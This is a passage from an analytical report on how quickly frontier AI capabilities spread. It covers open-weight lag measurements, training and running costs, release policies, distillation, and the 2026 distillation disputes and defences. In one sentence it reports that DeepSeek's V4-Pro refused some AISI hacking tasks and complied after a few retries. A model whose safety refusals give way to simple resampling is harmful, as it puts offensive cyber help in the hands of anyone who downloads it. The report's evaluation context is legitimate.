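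For this follower, the lag also understates how long a new capability stays out of reach. At the start, its best model is ten months behind the leader's, but it needs ten times as much effective compute to reach the level the leader has then. At fourfold growth a year, that takes $\ln 10 / \ln 4 \approx 1.66$ years, or about 20 months. This catch-up time is the relevant measure of how long a dangerous capability will stay with the leaders, but published comparisons usually give the lag between current best models.

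If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open models corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only $14^{1/3}$, or about 2.4 times. The leaders outspend some prominent developers of open models more than tenfold, so something other than spending must make up the remaining factor of four or more.

Tests that flatter open models could explain much of the discrepancy. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the true lag is nearer eight months, the effective gap is 5.8 times, since doubling the lag squares the ratio. Cheap copying of the leaders' outputs and methods, or a higher $g$, could explain the rest. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and followers get the full benefit, effective compute at the frontier grows about 52 times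 a year and a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of only seven months.

### The price of running a model

Most people who might gain a capability will download or rent a model rather than train one, so running costs matter more to them than training costs.

*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens the model uses by the lowest available price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of getting a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, the paper looks at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better methods.

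Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, which has fallen faster than the price per answer because recent models use more tokens to answer a question.

The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. On the science test in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The newest abilities start out expensive but get cheaper fastest. In 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of reasoning puzzles. If that cost fell 5 to 10 times a year, it would reach $30 within two to three years.

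Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses the same trend to argue that models which think for longer won't always be expensive to use. A hard task may be costly at first, but the cost of doing it soon drops. But prices could fall more slowly if computing power runs short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Sellers in that position have little reason to cut prices, even if their own costs fall.

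An individual can avoid the sellers by running a model at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. Even if the delay is twice as long, a capability that needed a data centre would run on a home computer within two years. But this happens only if somebody else trains a small model that good and publishes it, because the owner of the graphics card could not train it.

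The training and running figures do not confirm each other, because a change can easily help one and not the other. For instance, a developer who trains a small model for much longer than usual spends more on training to make the model cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets three popular estimates side by side: Epoch AI's older figure that compute needs halve every eight months, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the factor of 3 from *The Price of Progress*. The first is about training and the last is about running.

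### Gains that small developers miss

The worked example assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by undoing the improvements in a small modern model. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only about 8 times more efficient than an older kind of model. Multiplying the separate effects would give a gain of 22 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

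Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023, and adding other known improvements, gives a total gain of about 3,400 times. Two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At very small scales, the total gain could be as low as 20 times, which is less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

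These numbers call for some caution because the experiments used tiny models, while the conclusions concern models trained with many thousands of times more compute, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. If the pattern is right, it hurts a student training a model from scratch far more than a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget, because the laboratory's models are still large enough to get the big gains. Some improvements help everyone. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use.

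Gundlach and colleagues also show that fast measured progress may not help a follower. A series of ever larger transformers gets about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it shows no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary transformer. Somebody trying to match a 2025 model cannot save money by switching to the transformer, because the 2025 model already uses it, so the cost of matching that model falls only if somebody finds a new improvement.

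Scher's figures largely avoid this problem, since they compare the compute that recent models used to reach the same score. Nearly all of those models were transformers, so something else must have reduced the compute they needed. Better data is a likely candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and a recent open model with improvements in public training data over about the same period. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. GPT-2 learned mainly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer datasets draw on the whole web, and their makers train programs to pick out the pages that will improve a model most.

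If data matters this much, followers benefit from the public collections, which anyone can download, but are at a disadvantage without the leading companies' private data. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data, including practice environments in which models learn to carry out tasks, and they have no reason to share it.

Distillation complicates the measurements further. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. When followers distill a leader's model, the falling cost of a fixed capability partly reflects the leader's earlier spending, without which the followers could not have reached that capability at such a low cost.

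### Finding and sharing new methods

New methods can also be expensive to discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the compute needed in a small experiment but cuts it a thousandfold in a run ten billion times larger. A researcher with a small budget would see only a modest improvement and might well abandon it. Many ideas also look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Ho. The laboratories that can afford large experiments are therefore the most likely to find out which methods matter.

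Followers can avoid paying for this research themselves only if the leaders' results reach them. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish new methods, the methods spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year and the follower's only twofold, while the follower's spending otherwise keeps pace and the rest of the worked example is unchanged, the lag grows by nearly two months a year.

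Computing performance per dollar also varies between chips. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. Google designs the TPU itself and pays manufacturing partners to make it, so it avoids Nvidia's high margins. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, gave about a seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar in mid-2025. This measure is based on raw calculation, so it understates the H20's value for running models, where memory matters more.

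Efficiency may not keep improving at its present rate either. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if progress in methods depends on ever larger training runs, anything that limits compute, such as a shortage of energy or chips, will also slow progress in methods. Old capabilities would then stay expensive for longer. Ho thinks the link between compute and progress in methods is weaker, because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He attributes that improvement to better data.

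Progress could also become much faster if AI systems take over AI research. Ho doubts that this would produce an explosion, because the systems would still need compute for experiments and training runs. Even so, he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year at roughly 15% if AI research is automated. That would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to $10,000, but at first only for the laboratory whose systems found the new methods.

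## Open-weight releases and how far behind they are

How soon people can download a new capability depends on how far published models trail closed ones, and on whether developers keep publishing.

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model, then counting the days between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, so R1 was 130 days behind.

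After a release, the lag can keep growing until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but it was now 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Each model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, so lags measured that day make open models look closer to the frontier than they are at other times.

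Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over time. In October 2025 it compared the best scores of open and closed models since January 2023 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, though Epoch AI rounded it to three in the headline. In May 2026 it analyzed the year so far day by day and found a lag of four months. The lag may have grown slightly, but the method had also changed, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

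How researchers treat near-ties matters more than that difference. In May, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ in the same way. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of summer 2024, which put the gap at zero for a few weeks. Raschka, who uses another index and requires the open model to score at least as high, puts it 71 days behind.

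### Why the measurements disagree

The measured lag depends on the test as well as the counting rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in two ways for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave them 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It also had them attack simulated computer networks, including one attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

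The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested the same model, and yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, placed it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lags for this one model range from about three months to seven:

| Tester | Test | Closed model matched | Lag in months |
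|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed to 4 to 7 months. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also warns that the result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills. Its index has about fifteen tests, most of which measure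 how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Since both the model and the tests were different, this doesn't show that the gap has widened again since June.

To gauge how much tuning to public tests matters, *How far behind are open models* compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones. It measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached the same score, checking at every five percentage points on most tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Chinese laboratories presumably focus slightly more on tests than American ones because they want to look as if they are always close behind, but it would be naive to attribute their success to that alone.

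The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes serve the models badly. OpenAI's access to one of the private tests, FrontierMath, could have inflated closed models' scores.

The average lag also includes only cases where an open model caught up. If closed models had an ability that no open model ever matched, the average would leave it out, even though it would be the strongest evidence against inevitable spread.

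The largest differences show up on long tasks. In Amazon's (2026) comparison of its model Ergo with rivals, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2% on DeepSWE, a public programming test. On Amazon's own unpublished set of very long tasks, Fable scored 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. Amazon designed and ran this test, but it had little reason to invent a result in which its own model loses to Fable by 52 points. The fact that the tasks are unpublished can't fully explain the gap between Kimi and Fable, because Kimi also scored only about half as much as Fable on a public test of scientific work.

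Small differences in reliability could produce gaps like this. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99.5% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the task. The first completes a five-step task 98% of the time and the second 90%, so they look nearly equal. On a 100-step task, the rates are 61% and 13%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but short tests still hide much of the difference.

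A large gap in scores can still reflect a short lag. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored only 7.3% on Amazon's very long tasks, lower than both Ergo and Kimi. Closed models improved so quickly at such tasks during 2026 that a 50-point gap may represent a lag of only a few months.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, plotted the open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*Prediction*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin's straight-line extension of the trend reached zero around 3 December 2026.

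Raschka published his measurements that same day. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka used a different index, so this is not an exact test of the forecast, but a three-month lag is hard to reconcile with the forecast lag of zero.

Dborin also doubted the forecast. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other tests the gap grew moderately. Progress in coding seems to have driven much of the apparent convergence. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

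There is no good evidence that the lag is heading for zero, but none of these measurements shows the leaders pulling away. By Raschka's count, flagship open models since mid-2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at launch. During that time, frontier training became several times more expensive and the leaders published less about their methods. The lag still held roughly steady, as people who think spread is inevitable would expect.

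None of these figures includes the time a developer kept its model private before release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the withheld Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If a leader uses a model privately for three months and an open model matches it four months after release, the capability was out of the public's reach for seven months. Followers also hold models back before publishing them, but usually more briefly. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights before the end of the month. If leaders keep their best models private for longer, the measured lag could fall to zero while the true lag grows.

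### Who publishes weights and why

The lag also depends on whether companies choose to publish, and some have reversed their policies.

Meta has changed its policy on open weights twice in 2026. It had published the weights of its Llama models for three years, but Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported in April that Meta's new model, Muse Spark, would be closed. In August Meta published the weights of Glimmer, a much smaller model that it had trained on Muse Spark's outputs. In October it released an open version of Muse Spark, about six months after the closed one.

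Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company released the model because it wants everyone to have access to the best models. But Meta did not publish its own best model, Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, cited security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the most advanced technology closed. Wang also wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States and would be pleased to see Chinese developers use Meta's model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

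Alibaba divides its models in a similar way, though it has not quite reversed its policy. Epoch AI lists the large Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025) as available only through an API, but between those releases Alibaba published the weights of several smaller Qwen models. Baidu, the Chinese search company, became more open. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

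Other American companies returned to open models before Meta did. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026. Amazon followed with Ergo, its first fully open release at this level. Amazon says it did this because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. It also rents out computers, so it can earn money when people run a free model on them. In Europe, the French company Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it hopes will challenge the Chinese models.

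Developers can publish a model's weights and still keep some of the revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, quoted in Willison (2026), requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in a year. Meta's licence also limits commercial use. These terms can matter a lot to a hosting company, but a criminal who has downloaded the files can ignore them. The safeguards inside a published model are not much of an obstacle either. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

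Companies may publish weights to gain customers, prestige, influence over other developers or an advantage for their country, but all of these reasons can weaken. A follower with little revenue loses little by giving its model away and gains a lot of attention. If it catches up with the leaders, it could charge what they charge, and publishing would mean giving up much more revenue. Meta and Alibaba already seem to be responding to this incentive by keeping their strongest models closed and publishing others.

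### Whether one publisher is enough

People who think spread is inevitable can fairly reply that it takes only one publisher. If five companies keep their models closed and a sixth publishes an equally good one, everybody has the capability even though the other five held back.

Suppose six developers can build a certain model, and each has an 80% chance of keeping it closed. If they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it closed is $0.8^6$, or about 26%, so at least one probably releases the weights. With twelve developers, the chance that all of them keep it closed falls to about 7%.

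But these companies don't decide independently. They watch one another, and a frightening cyberattack could make all of them more cautious at once. Several of the best publishers also answer to the same government. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with Chinese open models alone and got nearly the same lags from July 2024 onwards, so Chinese companies alone could account for almost all of the open frontier for roughly two years. If the Chinese government had told them to stop releasing open models, the lag would have grown, perhaps by a lot.

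Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much the lag at the end of 2026 depended on which developers published open models. If Moonshot alone had not published its models, Zhipu and DeepSeek would still have supplied strong ones. Without any Chinese models, the best open model on 3 December would have been Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Ergo had been out for only two days. Before that, the best American open model, according to Meta, was Muse Spark Open, which scored well below Ergo on nearly all the tests Amazon reports. If every developer stopped publishing open models, the open frontier would fall further behind each time a closed model improved.

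The reply is more convincing over years than over months. Only a handful of companies can build a model close enough to the frontier to make a new capability public within four months. As the cost of a fixed capability falls, more companies can build it, and any of them might publish. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the rate used earlier, a $500 million training run would cost about $31 million after two years. Persuading or forcing every organisation with $31 million to keep its model closed would be far harder than restraining six companies.

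When one company stops releasing open-weight models, others may also take its place. Chinese companies already led in open models when Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and their lead gave American companies a reason to compete. By December, Meta had resumed releasing open models and Amazon had joined it, although neither had yet matched Kimi K3.1 Pro.

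## How followers copy the leaders

Some of the companies that publish strong open models have less than a tenth of the compute of Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI sees three ways for such a company to keep up. It can invent better methods than the leaders have, reimplement the leaders' methods, or train its own models on the output of the leaders' models. All three help a follower get more out of its compute, but they narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders.

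### Inventing and reimplementing

Invention takes good researchers and a lot of experimental compute, and it is the only one of the three that could put a follower in front. DeepSeek has had some success with it. When developers train a language model by trial and error, they often use a second large model to estimate how well the first should be expected to do. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, does without the second model. The model being trained answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

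$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Dropping the second model saves memory and compute, which helps most when a laboratory is short of both.

But DeepSeek published GRPO, so the leaders can use it too. Epoch AI also points out that the biggest advances came from companies with plenty of compute. Google and OpenAI developed modern transformer language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute. Epoch AI expects the leaders to keep finding new methods at least as fast as their poorer rivals.

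In reimplementation, a follower builds its own version of a method using what it has learned from papers, gossip or new colleagues. Sometimes knowing that a rival has succeeded is enough. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Before OpenAI announced o1, training a model to reason at length was a gamble. Afterwards, laboratories knew that the idea worked, and several had reasoning models within months.

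Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders can also copy followers. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but the effect does not look big enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

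### How distillation works

Distillation is different because it favours followers. The only stronger models a leader can learn from are its own unreleased ones, while a follower can learn from any model that a leader sells.

Language models write one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the student gives it $p(v)$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

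$$-\sum_v q(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

at every position in the text. The student therefore also learns which other tokens the teacher considered plausible.

A competitor can't usually do this, because APIs don't give out the necessary probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. It gets only the text that the teacher wrote. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training reduces

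$$-\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. People still call this distillation, though Interconnects thinks "synthetic data" describes it better.

Suppose a follower wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of faulty programs and has the teacher fix each one. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that don't work, and trains the student on the rest. The teacher can also write new exercises or mark the student's answers. The follower gains most if it can see the reasoning the teacher writes before answering, because it can then train the student on the intermediate steps as well as the result.

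Buying answers from a leader's model also helps a follower that is short of chips, because the leader's chips in effect do part of the follower's computing. Interconnects notes that a laboratory can have more money than it can spend on research compute, and that paying for a rival's API by the query is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

### How much the student gains

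DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by using R1 to teach several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares the students with their teacher on three tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, MATH consists mostly of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions with four possible answers. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

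| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model still solves most of the MATH problems, but it scores only about nine points above chance on GPQA. A small model can apparently learn how to work through familiar kinds of problems, but it has less room for the knowledge that hard science questions require.

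The training data consisted of 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pretrained the student models on about 4,500 times as many tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that, without distillation, matching the students' GPQA scores would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. These estimates differ too much to rely on any one test. There is little evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Epoch AI concludes, without much confidence, that distillation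 can make a follower's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks.

That would be enough to explain a lot. In the worked example earlier, effective compute at the frontier grew 14-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trailed by about ten months. If distillation makes its compute go four times further, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and the lag is

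$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 14} \approx 0.35 \text{ years},$$

or about four months, which is what Epoch AI measured for open models. The agreement may be a coincidence. If the true lag is nearer eight months, a saving of only 1.7 times would explain it.

### What the student does not learn

A follower saves less if it wants its model to have a broader range of abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require remembering facts, and a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers had in mind but less well on other tasks.

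Distilled models may also be less reliable. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, finds that open models handle long contexts less well and that their users have to restart long tasks more often than users of Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Lambert doesn't attribute this to distillation, but distillation could plausibly contribute, because the student trains on sequences of steps that the teacher chose. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that its training data hardly covers, and a long task has many steps at which this can happen.

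Reinforcement learning deals with this problem by having a model attempt tasks itself and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The model practises recovering from its own mistakes, so another model's attempts cannot replace its own. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A follower therefore has to pay for that compute however much of Claude's output it has collected. It also needs training environments, such as a simulated office computer with tasks to complete and a program that checks the results. Lambert says that followers buy these at a steep discount some time after the leading American laboratories do. Abilities can therefore also spread through these purchases, even if distillation is cut off.

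Using a teacher's output well is also a research problem. Interconnects reports many cases in which data from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. A laboratory has to experiment to learn what to ask the teacher for, which outputs to keep and how to mix them with its other training data.

### The dispute of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic said the companies wanted Claude's strongest abilities, which were reasoning through long tasks, using software tools and programming. It was highly confident about who was responsible, partly because it had traced some accounts to particular researchers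 at DeepSeek.

The number of exchanges matters more than the number of companies named. Interconnects judged DeepSeek's share too small to make a real difference to its next model. It estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, which it thought could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But it doubted that distillation was crucial to these laboratories' abilities.

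The accusations grew during the year. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). That is about nine times as many as the three campaigns it had reported in February combined.

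China rejected the charge against Moonshot and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some noted Kimi K3's technical innovations. Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

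Xia's dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 was responsible for most of what K3 can do, but they don't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Fable was already the subject of a public dispute by 11 June, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on it, so Moonshot could have had at least a month to use it. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 earlier and used Fable's answers only in post-training.

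In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a much stronger view in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. The advisory is careless in at least one place, where it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out months before either existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The "critical core" description is also hard to reconcile with how much MiniMax and Zhipu spend on their own experiments.

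Anthropic argues that if the Chinese laboratories' progress depends heavily on American models, people are wrong to treat it as proof that chip controls have failed.

### Closing off the reasoning

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. It said distilled models were a concern because they approach the frontier without comparably strong safeguards, and it accused Zhipu of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models.

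The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许, reports these figures and describes three layers of defence: Anthropic limits who can read the reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

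OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Like Anthropic, OpenAI found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

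Summaries of a model's reasoning are still useful for distillation, but the share of the benefit they preserve depends on the student model's score before training. A student that started at 65% would have gained 15.4 points from full reasoning and 6.8 from summaries, less than half as much. One that started at 40% would have kept almost four-fifths of the gain when trained on summaries.

A 99% cut may also leave a distiller with enough data to be useful. If a distiller that once collected 150 to 400 billion tokens now gets 1% to 10% of that, it still has 1.5 to 40 billion, and DeepSeek used 4 billion to train the models it distilled from R1. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure counts reasoning tokens, and training a model to carry out long tasks probably takes more data than training it to do mathematics.

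So far the measures have had no visible effect on the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, was only two months behind. But Moonshot could have trained it on data it had collected or bought before the new defences, so models released in 2027 will be a much better test. If they stay three or four months behind, distillation was probably never the main reason for their developers' success.

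The defences also have drawbacks for the leaders. Anthropic told customers that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It also warned that distillers would switch to less protected models if other developers did not do the same. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the model's reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

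### If leaders withhold their best models

As long as leaders sell access to their best models, distillation can keep followers close behind. Distillation alone can't put them ahead, because a follower has to wait for a release, collect answers, and then train and test its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it depended on Anthropic's models.

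A student model can still surpass the teacher it was distilled from. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic also had its own data and a fast cycle of experiments. A Chinese laboratory could overtake an American one in the same way, though its lead would come from its own work.

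Leaders could stop followers from distilling their best models by keeping those models internal, offering them only to selected customers, or releasing them only inside their own products. Under the worked example's assumptions, a follower that lost a fourfold gain from distillation would go from four months behind to about ten. If the true lag is already eight months, the follower would fall only about two months further behind.

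Commercial pressure discourages leading laboratories from withholding access to their models. Interconnects predicts that none will soon stop selling API access. Anthropic tried a milder restriction in June by quietly making Fable 5 less helpful to people developing competing models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Customers objected to the secrecy, and within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

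Followers may learn indirectly even from a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. Leading laboratories use internal models to produce training data for the models they sell, so some of the internal models' capability reaches the market in a weaker form that distillers can copy. Followers can also learn from one another's open models, which no leader can withdraw. Withholding would work best for abilities, such as advanced hacking, that a leader deliberately kept out of everything it sold. Followers would then have to rely on their own experiments and whatever they could find out about how the leader had succeeded.

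## Unwritten skill in frontier training

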